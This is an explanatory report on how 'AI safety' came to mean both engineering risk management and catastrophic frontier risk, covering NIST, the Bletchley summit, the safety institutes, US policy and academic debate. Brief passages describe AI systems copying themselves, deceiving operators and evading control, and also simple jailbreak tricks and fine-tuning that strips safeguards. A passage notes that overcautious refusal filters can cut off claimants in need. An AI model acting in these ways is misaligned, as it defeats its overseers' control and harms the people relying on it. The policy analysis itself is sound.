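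Deliberate misuse fits these lists least well. For example, a nurse who wants to kill a patient might use her own login to ask an AI system what dose would be lethal. ISO/IEC define security as resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts meant to harm "a system", but the nurse is authorized and intends to harm a person. NIST mentions misuse of a model when it discusses resilience, under the heading "secure and resilient". Whether her act also reveals a safety failure depends on whether the defined conditions include malicious nurses. Most hospitals would not think to include them, and would probably argue that she could have found the dose in a textbook.

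### Whether the definition excludes catastrophe

As worded, the list definition of safety applies however many lives are in danger, though people who compare the two senses of safety often claim that the list sense covers only small accidents. The definition applies to an AI system that runs a city's water treatment and endangers human life by adding far too much chlorine, and it would also apply to a system that killed everyone on Earth.

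NIST's framework also counts harm to society and to the planet among the negative impacts of AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists long-term, low-probability and systemic risks among those AI poses. NIST says that if "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop in a safe manner until people can manage the risks sufficiently, which is an unusually strong instruction for a voluntary document. The instruction covers development, so it could apply before a company has released anything. NIST did not, however, define "catastrophic" in this passage or explain how an organization would find out that such a risk was present.

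The definition leaves out dangers that arise in conditions nobody has defined. Engineers can test the water system with broken sensors, bad data and careless operators because they know these things happen. They are less likely to have listed a system that finds a way onto the internet and copies itself to another company's computers. Conditions written for the original server would not describe the new one. Arguments about the risk of losing control concern situations like this, in which the system helps change the conditions under which people judged it safe.

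It also leaves out capabilities that aren't tied to a particular deployment. The testing official in the first section wanted to know whether a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can ask this before it has any customers. Suppose the model can, and a thousand companies build products on it, including the hospital's dosing program. Each company defines its own conditions of use and checks its own product. The dosing program passes because no doctor asks it for help with a pathogen, and the other 999 products may pass for similar reasons, even though the underlying model can still help someone make a weapon.

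The gap is clearer when a model is stolen. NIST lists model theft among common security concerns, so a developer that follows the framework should protect against it. But a thief can use a stolen model outside the conditions the developer defined.

A developer could define the conditions broadly, for example as any use by anyone who can obtain the model, and the definition would then cover use by terrorists and thieves. In the framework, NIST also asks organizations to track unanticipated and emergent risks, and to respond when they identify a previously unknown risk. However, a developer cannot test every use by every person, and because "endangered" has no threshold, almost any capable general-purpose model would fail under such broad conditions. The developer would need a separate way to decide which dangerous capabilities matter and how much of each is too much. The framework offers little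 help with this, since NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance and concedes that unresolved problems in setting one may make risk management frameworks hard to apply in some contexts.

The claim is therefore wrong about the size of the harm but partly right about its source. The definition suits a catastrophe that a known system could cause in a known setting, but it doesn't work well for judging what a model might enable anywhere.

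### The definition in 2026

NIST's voluntary definition remains current, and US guidance for critical infrastructure still builds on the framework that contains it. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security organized its safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators around the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or sector. *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and plans for another on critical infrastructure.

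Sheh and Stanley (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note dated April 7, that the infrastructure profile will use the trustworthiness characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF". The profile will therefore inherit the framework's definition of safety, which the note does not quote. Sheh and Stanley also want to harmonize definitions across AI, infrastructure and related fields. This could be useful, because power plant engineers already have their own vocabulary for safety and may not want a second one.

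Their examples are close to traditional safety engineering. They include robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems, and programs that gradually reduce their performance in bad conditions while alerting a human supervisor. Sheh and Stanley stress predictable behavior and fail-safe operation, in which a system that breaks down moves to a harmless state. The lists' sense of safety suits power plants and railways well, because the equipment has a defined job and its operators know many of the hazards.

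NIST is also revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction most clearly applies to a passage that asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. The definition of safety includes protecting "the environment" but doesn't mention the climate, so NIST could comply without changing that definition. NIST may change more than the plan requires. It does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

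ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022), from which NIST quotes its definition of safety, may also change. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists it as current but under review. If ISO/IEC reword the definition, NIST will have to decide whether to adopt the new wording or keep quoting the old edition.

NIST continues to build on the 2023 framework. In August 2026, its paper *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* cited the 2023 framework as a reason for proposing a new evaluation method. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed the agency to call the technology "super intelligence", and NIST now calls its laboratory's AI program the "SI Program". The first item on the program's list of work is testing for "Trustworthy SI".

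## How one word came to carry both meanings in government, 2023 to 2024

When NIST published its framework in January 2023, officials who called an AI system safe usually meant it in the engineering sense. By the end of that year, 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed a declaration on the "safety risks" of frontier AI, and the British and American governments had each announced an AI safety institute. Governments kept using the older meaning alongside the new one, often in the same document and without noting the switch.

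### Bletchley Park

The UK government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), said that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be physical, psychological or economic, whether deliberate or accidental, and can affect one person or the whole world. The definition therefore covers a chatbot that persuades someone to take out a bad loan.

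The officials then limited the summit mainly to misuse and loss of control. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to national policymakers. They said they did not mean to minimize these harms, and the split made sense for a two-day meeting of about 100 people. But anyone who saw only the summit's name and agenda would have concluded that "AI safety" meant misuse and loss of control.

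Officials also set the scope by what a system could do, regardless of where people used it. In a diagram, the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* puts frontier models in scope, along with narrow systems that have dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It leaves out low-risk narrow systems and general models behind the frontier. The diagram has no obvious place for a narrow program that can kill patients by mistake, such as the hospital's dosing tool.

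The discussion paper, which did not state government policy, groups the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include false information, lost jobs and bias. Misuse includes cyberattacks, disinformation, and biological or chemical weapons. The officials expected frontier AI to lower the barriers for less skilled attackers, but noted that studies had not yet shown whether models helped more than an ordinary web search. Loss of control could happen if people handed over more and more decisions until taking them back became too difficult, or if AI systems actively sought influence, which would require both the disposition and the ability. Many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, while many others feared that it could be permanent and catastrophic.

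The officials let the groups overlap. To show that organizations were already handing control to misaligned AI, they cited medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients and recommended incorrect prescriptions. They also described discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because its developers had not intended it. A wrong prescription could therefore count both as an ordinary safety failure and as an early step toward losing control. The two readings call for different remedies, since better tests and a more careful pharmacist can fix a hospital's dosing program but would do little about a system that seeks power.

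The frontier sense also came into use without equivalents of the methods engineers had developed for the older one, such as safety integrity levels. According to the UK government, safety testing of frontier AI had "no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices".

The countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the first paragraph, they affirm that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Safety here seems to include trustworthiness, whereas for NIST it is one part of trustworthiness. In the third paragraph, safety is part of a long list that includes human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. In the fourth, they say that "particular safety risks"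 arise at the frontier from misuse and problems of control, with "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

A diplomat could endorse this text with any of the three meanings in mind, which probably made agreement easier. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups work together without agreeing on its exact definition. However, the groups may later find they agreed to different things.

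### Two institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute at the same time. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers expected its first evaluations to cover four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities are abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or acquire a weapon.
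- Societal impacts include biased outputs, privacy harms and psychological effects.
- System safety and security concerns how well a model's safeguards withstand people who try to break them.
- Loss of control covers abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

The institute's agenda was wider than the summit's because it included bias. But the institute would examine only the most advanced AI, so it would not have covered an older program that sorted benefit claims unfairly. The ministers also gave it no regulatory powers and wrote that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. They wrote that its evaluations were not meant "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", because an evaluation might fail to find the limits of what a model could do.

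The US government announced its own institute in the same week. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, listed its tasks as producing guidelines, tools, benchmarks and recommendations for identifying and reducing AI risk, and sharing information with its British counterpart. The government placed the institute inside NIST, a sensible home given the agency's long experience with measurement and standards. NIST had published its list of trustworthiness characteristics that January, so the same agency now had a definition of "safe" based on defined conditions of use and an institute whose name used "safety" in a much less settled way. An official who asked NIST for help with AI safety could have been asking about a hospital's dosing program or a model that might help build a weapon.

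The American institute formally launched in February 2024, according to Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024). Both governments have since renamed their institutes.

### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles is that AI must be "safe and secure". This principle covers resilience against misuse and the dangers that AI poses in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It also covers labels for AI-generated content and systems that "function as intended", which is closer to what NIST calls reliability.

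Workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy each come under a different principle. Some of these principles also cover safety in its older meanings. Employers should not use AI in ways that introduce "new health and safety risks", and mistakes by AI in fields such as healthcare and transportation could harm patients. NIST had defined "safe" in its framework nine months earlier, but the order's statement of principles mentions that framework only under equity and civil rights, not under the principle headed "safe and secure".

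The frontier sense is clearest in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's order. It means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model that someone could easily modify to do these things also counts, even if its developer has added safeguards.

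This definition covers what NIST's "defined conditions" leave out. It applies to a model before any hospital or company uses it, and the model's status would stay the same if a thief removed the safeguards. But the definition does not help determine whether a particular product built on the model works well enough for the people who depend on it.

Wang reads the order as extending safety to everything from civil rights to biosecurity. Someone who knew only the title could easily take the whole order to be about "AI safety", but the text supports Wang's reading less well, because Biden put most of these concerns under separate principles.

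### "Safety-impacting" AI

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, defines two categories of AI that require extra care, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting".

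AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of any of the following:

- human life or well-being, including mental health and freedom from harassment
- the climate or environment
- critical infrastructure, including voting systems
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information

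OMB's definition mostly follows the list sense. Three of its four items are close to NIST's life, health, property and environment, though OMB stretched them to cover elections and government secrets. According to Fearnley and Habli, traditional safety assessments did consider severe psychological injury but gave priority to direct and often physical harm. OMB's inclusion of harassment is an example of what they call "concept creep", the gradual widening of terms related to harm.

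The memo follows the list sense even more closely in the risks it covers, which OMB limited to those that arise when an agency relies on AI outputs in its own decisions or actions. OMB presumed that AI was safety-impacting when agencies used it for tasks such as controlling dams, moving vehicles or diagnosing patients. The presumed uses also include controlling the design of hazardous biological agents. That covers a government laboratory that uses AI in its own work, but not someone outside government who asks a commercial model for help with a pathogen.

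Agencies had to test the AI in conditions as close as possible to its real use, and people who had not worked directly on its development had to review the results. Agencies then had to monitor the AI and repeat the tests at least once a year and after any significant modification. If a risk exceeded "an acceptable level" and they could not reduce it enough, they had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable. This threshold is close to Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk. OMB did not give a figure for the acceptable level, so in practice agencies had to make much of that judgment themselves.

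The frontier sense has only a minor role. OMB mentioned outputs that make it easier for people to cause intentional harm as one possible source of risk. It also encouraged agencies buying generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models, to require adequate testing and safeguards in their contracts. This was a recommendation, whereas the tests for safety-impacting uses were mandatory unless an agency obtained a waiver or an extension.

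Rights-impacting AI included systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, policing or government benefits. OMB required further protections for these systems, such as checks for discrimination, notice of adverse decisions and, where practicable, a way to appeal to a person. Medical uses were on both lists, since a faulty diagnosis can threaten a patient's health and deprive her of care she is entitled to.

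### The dispute over the name

Some critics thought the summit's agenda was too narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued beforehand that current AI systems were in many cases already causing significant harm, and that policymakers should consider a wide variety of systems. It also pointed out that there was no agreed way to determine whether a model was "frontier".

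Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the summit, made a similar point with an example that Wang quotes. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI), she asked, is that not "existential for her"? Harris was using "existential" for the ruin of one person's life, while people who worry about existential risk use it for threats to humanity's survival. Her question challenges the assumption that only the second deserves a summit, though it does not show that the two problems are the same. The woman's case also fits neither sense of safety well. The harm is far below the scale of a catastrophe, and under NIST's definition it would count only if the threat endangered her life or health. An engineer might not record a failure if the program that made the images worked as its maker intended.

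The philosopher John Tasioulas objected instead that the declaration stretched safety to cover nearly all values. The declaration's first paragraph supports this objection, since it is hard to think of a value that "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" would exclude. The objection applies less to the third paragraph because it lists safety separately from fairness, privacy and other issues.

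By March 2024 some people who worried about catastrophe were complaining that the term had become too broad. Albergotti (2024) quoted Yudkowsky in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor. Yudkowsky wanted different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks use it to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which has long been concerned with existential risk, suggested that people name their particular concern, such as deepfakes. ISO and IEC had similarly told drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

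The article also reported that someone who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI feared that grouping bioweapons with disputes about content moderation would make "AI safety" sound like what conservatives call "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was already saying something similar, and thought people focused on diversity benefited from the confusion. Albergotti compared the situation to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

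Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, replied in the same article that AI safety had always been a broad term, and that the British institute was the one trying to narrow it. Her history is only partly convincing. Internet companies have long had "trust and safety" teams that deal with problems such as fraud and harassment. But discrimination was not among the eight types of risk in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 AI safety papers, and many people who took up the term "AI safety" around 2015 were worried about extinction.

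Nelson had a better argument that did not depend on history. In 2023 she had written in *Science* that unchecked technology threatens human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe means protecting those values too. People already harmed by AI have a strong claim to protection, whatever one thinks about extinction. The name also brought money and attention. Governments had just created institutes for "safety", so people whose concerns fell outside the word had reason to fear that their work would not be funded. This is a good case for funding work on present harms, but a weaker one for also calling that work "safety", because a test for unfair loans won't find a model that can help make a weapon.

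The political worry looks reasonable in hindsight, though events did not prove it right. In January 2025, after President Trump took office, an order in the Federal Register (2025) described Executive Order 14110 as revoked and directed officials to review every action taken under it, including work on both weapons and equity. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* later rescinded and replaced M-24-10. A shared label may have made it easier to discard everything together, but a new administration could have revoked its predecessor's order anyway.

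### The two senses side by side

The table shows how people typically used the two senses in 2023 and 2024.

| | List sense | Frontier sense |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A deployed system in a particular use | Mainly a model, including its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| Which harms count | Danger to life, health, property or the environment, at any scale | Catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon or a permanent loss of control |
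| What causes them | Design flaws, failures, and predictable mistakes by users | Deliberate misuse, malfunction, or a system that resists control |
| What evidence they use | Tests in realistic conditions, monitoring and incident records | Tests for dangerous capabilities and attempts to break safeguards |
| Who sets the acceptable level | Regulators where rules exist, otherwise often the organization using the system | Mostly the developer, because governments had few binding rules |
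| What the remedy is | Redesign the system, add human checks, limit the use or stop it | Strengthen safeguards, prevent theft, restrict or withhold the model, or pause its development |

Actual documents don't always follow these distinctions. NIST's framework tells organizations to halt development when catastrophic risks are present, and the British institute planned to test for bias. The difference in the first row explains much of the rest of the table. A judgment about a deployed system can change when the hospital using it hires a new pharmacist, while a judgment about a model's capabilities applies wherever people can obtain the model.

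### A chatbot in a benefits office

Wang notes that a model can meet one standard of safety and fail the other. Suppose a benefits office builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model so claimants can ask which payments they qualify for. Each month, 10,000 of them ask about a payment that covers prescription medicines.

A government institute has tested the model. It found no serious help with weapons or major cyberattacks and no sign that the model deceives its operators, so the model passes in the frontier sense. But the office has given the chatbot last year's rules, so it wrongly tells 1 claimant in 200, or 50 people a month, that they don't qualify. Thirty of them phone the office anyway and learn the truth. The other 20 give up, and some stop taking medicines they need. When clerks answered these questions, their mistakes led 4 people a month to give up. The office had decided to tolerate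 no more than 5, so the chatbot fails in the list sense. The institute's tests could not have found the fault, because it was in a document that the office uploaded later.

The office then loads the current rules and has a clerk check every negative answer. After that, only 3 people a month give up because of a mistake. Soon the developer releases a stronger version of the model, which follows the rules more accurately, and the number falls to 1. The office repeats its tests, as M-24-10 would have required after such a change, and the chatbot passes easily.

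The stronger model is also better at biology. Through the developer's app, a person with modest laboratory training can get it to guide him through making a dangerous pathogen, so the model now fails in the frontier sense. The office's tests could detect that the upgrade made the chatbot safer for claimants, but not that it made the model more dangerous to everyone. The office could block biology questions on its website, but people could still use the developer's app. Under Biden's order, the model would count as dual-use with or without such a filter.

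OMB's categories could have caused a further mistake. OMB listed decisions about access to medication under both rights and safety, but decisions about eligibility for benefits only under rights. An official who thought of the chatbot only as a benefits tool might have put it under rights and never asked whether claimants were going without their medicines.

### How the shared word misleads

A company selling the chatbot could truthfully advertise that it follows NIST's framework. Its tests probably covered only the questions that claimants ask, but a buyer might take the advertisement as evidence that the underlying model poses no catastrophic risk. Conformity with a list has some value as evidence, because an organization that monitors its systems, protects them from theft and knows how to shut them down is better prepared for a catastrophe than one that does none of this. But the organization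 may still have no idea what an expert with bad intentions could do with the model.

The reverse mistake is to treat a catastrophic-risk evaluation as clearance for a particular use. A benefits office might take "The government's safety institute has tested this model" as a reason to install the model, although the UK government had said that its institute would not certify systems as safe. The institute also planned to examine bias and privacy, which makes it easier to assume that somebody has already checked the office's concerns. But nobody at the institute would have seen the office's rules or known which claimants would give up after one wrong answer. A bad result would be more useful to the office than a good one, because if the testers broke the model's safeguards within minutes, the office should expect some visitors to its website to do the same.

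People also mistake a chatbot's politeness for safety. A manager trying it out might type an insult or ask for a racist joke, then conclude from its polite refusal that it is safe. That test doesn't show whether its answers follow this year's rules. An overcautious filter could also harm claimants, for instance if it cut off a woman who mentioned violence at home while asking for emergency housing money.

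Refusals are also poor evidence about catastrophic risk. A model that declines to explain how to make a pathogen may still know how. In 2023, according to the UK government, people could often get past a model's safeguards with simple tricks, such as telling it to begin its answer by agreeing. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model could remove its safety features fairly cheaply through further training. Refusals may still deter casual users, so developers have reason to keep them. To learn how much protection refusals give, testers have to measure the skill and time needed to defeat them, and what the model can do afterward.

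## What researchers say "safety" should cover, 2023 to 2026

Once governments were using both meanings of "safety" in the same documents, researchers began to argue about which one the word should have. They disagreed mainly about which harms should count and whether a model can be unsafe independently of how people use it.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli use the idea of concept creep to explain how "safety" came to cover so much. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the idea in 2016 to describe how words for harm widen in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread to adults in workplaces and to messages sent online. Haslam calls this extension to new kinds of behavior horizontal creep. The word also came to include milder cases, such as single or unintended acts, which he calls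 vertical creep.

To show that the meaning of "safety" has crept too, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition partly because standards such as IEC 61508 already build on it and partly because people in the field broadly agree on what it means.

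Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in concerns about existential risk and about systemic injustice, such as a hiring program that puts women at a disadvantage or fake news that weakens trust in elections. They find vertical creep in the growing concern with emotional wellbeing. Safety engineers have long counted trauma as harm, but some researchers now want safety tests for language models to cover anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot as well. Fearnley and Habli think the technology itself drives much of this change. A chatbot can keep a lonely teenager talking late into the night, which older technology such as a pressure vessel cannot do.

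Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider meaning. People who manage risks may notice more kinds of harm and how one leads to another. They also expect better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. If "safety" can mean many things, people writing a safety case will have to say which harms they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit is more of a hope than a finding. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration used "safe" in several ways and did not say which they meant.

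The drawbacks they describe are easier to observe. Researchers disagree about what belongs to the field, and some who work on safe AI do not want the label because they associate it with effective altruism and longtermism, two movements that have promoted work on existential risk. A field that covers every bad outcome may also become too vague to guide anyone.

Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the word "operationally meaningless", and that keeping only the traditional meaning could leave serious harms unaddressed. They do not say whether the creep in the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall, but they ask people to state which meaning they are using.

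Fearnley and Habli's account fits injustice and wellbeing better than it fits existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety tradition to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did not start from safety engineering. On that history, two groups with different worries ended up using the same word, which is not quite the same as one group stretching its meaning. Human extinction is also harm to human health, so the baseline already covers it. The frontier sense adds a new cause of harm, a machine that resists control. It also adds a further loss that Fearnley and Habli mention, the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. They acknowledge in a note that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, not only an earlier meaning with a later one.

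The meaning of "safety" may still be changing. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on discussions with people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. One of them said that a community's expectations of a model change as people there use it more, and that this changes what counts as safe.

### Habli's definition

In 2024, Habli proposed defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is close to the definition in Guide 51, and most of what is new is in how he explains the terms.

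Habli takes "use" to mean the AI in its technical, physical and social setting, including the people who rely on it. He takes "caused" to cover indirect as well as direct effects, so it includes a diagnostic program misleading a doctor as well as a driverless car's software steering it into a wall. "Freedom" is never certain, so whoever claims it should say how confident they are and why. Habli recommends using a safety case to do this.

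Habli departs furthest from the engineering tradition in what he counts as "harm". He wants AI safety to be both "expansive and specific". It should consider discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy along with injuries, but keep the specialist methods that engineers developed for physical and psychological harm. The hospital program that recommends too little pain relief for one ethnic group would therefore be unsafe under his definition, whereas NIST would treat this mainly as a fairness problem.

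The definition is less clear about the frontier sense. A terrorist who gets help from a model causes harm by using AI, so the wording seems to include him, but Habli also says that people in system safety treat malicious harm as a security event. The word "use" is also unclear. An unreleased model could still be stolen, or could cause damage while its developers are testing it. Training and testing could be called "uses", but Habli's examples encourage readers to think of hospitals and cars, and those readers might not include them.

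### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, do take a side. They ask which research belongs to the field of AI safety and compare three answers.

| Conception | Research belongs if it aims to | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prevent or reduce any harm from developing or deploying AI | Designing new forms of political representation |
| Catastrophic | Prevent catastrophic harm from future systems | Reducing bias in loan decisions |
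| Engineering | Reduce harm with the methods of safety engineering | Philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many researchers would accept the first answer if asked, but often talk and act as if the second were true. (Most of the 383 peer-reviewed papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed were about something other than catastrophe.) Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the first answer to guide practice too. To choose between the concepts, they ask which would serve people best. They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help to reduce harm from AI.

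On the first test, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. A method for working out how a model reaches its answers, for example, has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models also produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Restricting the field to catastrophe would split such work in two, while restricting it to engineering would exclude the arguments about power-seeking machines that started much of the research. They think a field wider than harm prevention would have no unifying purpose.

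For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organized around one of the conceptions. The first chooses which projects to fund and which experts to consult only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two do the same, except that one automatically sets aside work on smaller or present harms, and the other sets aside work that does not use engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent more harm. They add that in the catastrophic community, two people could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the one who claimed the result would carry over to future systems would count as a safety researcher.

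They therefore recommend that research on bias and research on catastrophe appear at the same conferences, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of safety research not insist that it mention extinction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a concept this broad excludes many moral questions about AI, because those questions are not about preventing harm. One can ask whether a benefits office has the right to let a machine decide claims, even if the machine never makes a mistake. One can also value an explanation for its own sake, or seek justice for a person whom a system has already hurt. In practice, though, the line is hard to draw. They put questions of power and legitimacy outside the field, yet they list "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to it. Whether a project counts as safety research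 seems to depend on whether its author describes the problem as a harm, which most authors could do.

A second objection is that work on catastrophe might get lost in such a large field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not, but give no estimate. Their comparison is also a little unfair, because they measure narrower communities against a broad one that they assume ranks projects by merit. Real funders might find it much easier to count wrongly refused benefits than to estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and assess. A separate budget for rare disasters is one way to stop everyday problems from absorbing all the money. Yudkowsky, who had objected to a single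 broad label, told Albergotti that "broadening definitions is usually foolish".

They therefore make a stronger case for shared conferences and teams than for a single label. Their concept also defines which research belongs to a field but doesn't provide a way to tell when a system is safe. To judge whether its dosing program is good enough, the hospital still needs a defined use and a tolerable level of risk.

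### Whether a model can be unsafe

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would drop the term "AI safety". His letter *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* appeared in the newsletter The Batch on February 12, 2025, the same week that Vice President J.D. Vance said at a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like a laptop, and that only its applications can be safe or unsafe. He thinks people should stop harmful applications, such as fake pornography and bad medical diagnoses, but he considers "AI safety" as flawed a notion as "laptop safety". He prefers "responsible AI" because it places the duty on the people who build and use applications.

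Ng is right that much depends on the application. The same model can draft harmless letters in one hospital and dangerous ones in another, and Leveson would agree that nobody can judge safety from one component. But Ng also says that an airplane can be unsafe because of how it was built, even with a skilled pilot. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI model is more like a laptop or an airplane. If a model will guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it does so because of how its developer built it, and it will do so in every application that doesn't block such requests. Governments restrict who can buy explosives without first finding out how each customer plans to use them. Laptops can also be unsafe because of how they are built, since their batteries can catch fire.

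Like Ng, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, insist on judging AI by its use, but they want much stricter assessment, whereas Ng wants to build faster. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning that these groups keep the terms of safety engineering but replace its methods.

Khlaaf and Myers West first ask who decides how much risk is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the formal analysis of risk, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. He held that in a democracy experts should calculate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the public has made no comparable decision about AI, and that companies have set their own limits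 instead.

In their view, developers have also changed what they measure. Many test whether a model does what people intend, or what dangerous things it can do. Neither test shows whether the model is safe in a particular job, because a system can do what people intended and still hurt somebody. Khlaaf had made this argument in a 2023 paper that reappeared as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). She wrote that developers "abdicate safety" when they equate it with a system meeting its intent. The Mars Polar Lander illustrates her point, since its software did what its engineers had asked.

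The criticism applies to some alignment work more than the rest. A benchmark that scores how well an assistant follows instructions measures only whether it does what people want. But concern about alignment began partly with the problem that Khlaaf and Myers West say alignment work neglects. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, destroys the world by pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the risk target, when the target should come first. In the pressure vessel example, the parties first agreed on a tolerable risk, and an engineer then worked out how often the protective device could fail without exceeding that risk. Someone would then write a safety case, arguing from evidence that the installed device meets this target. If the people who write the case can also set the target,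 they may choose one that their system already meets.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most worried about defence, where an official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that a system has met military standards when it has not. They describe Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. The group relied on broad capability tests, and the department followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also report that the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when choosing targets, despite evidence that the models were inaccurate in Arabic. A high score on general puzzles would not have revealed this problem. They note that aviation regulators check a particular design against the requirements for its use, rather than certifying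 vehicles in general.

These examples show armed forces relying on poorly tested systems, but they don't establish that the new vocabulary was the cause. An army in a hurry might have skipped the tests regardless of what the companies called them.

### The reply from general-purpose models

The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that developers of general-purpose models often have no particular use to assess. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that generative and frontier models disrupt nearly all the premises of the classical safety case. Often, assessors can at best show that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, and those may never have been certified either.

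Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The 2026 paper also gives them some support, finding that the thresholds developers and regulators use in place of a tolerable level of risk, such as a model's capability score, are often incomplete or depend on context.

The reply is weak for military uses, because an army that translates intercepted calls knows the language, the speakers' likely dialects and what will happen if the translation is wrong. It can define the conditions of use and test the system in them. A developer's general tests can't replace that testing.

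The reply is much stronger for dangers that arise before anyone deploys a model. Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to know whether a thief could use it to make a pathogen. No hospital, army or benefits office is using the model yet, so there is no operating environment to describe. Testing what the model can do gives the most direct evidence available. Khlaaf and Myers West call many claims about such capabilities speculative, but testers can measure whether a model gives a novice useful help with biology. The two researchers accept that combining capability tests with systematic safety thinking can be constructive. They also point out that governments have dealt with the misuse of new technology before, as with nuclear proliferation and computer crime. By that reasoning, one could call protection against misuse "security", which Singhal argues is mostly what company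 frameworks provide.

Each kind of test therefore measures something the other cannot. Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that capability tests should never count as approval for a particular use. But if their definition of "safety" were the only one allowed, it would be hard to say what is wrong with a dangerous model that is still in the laboratory.

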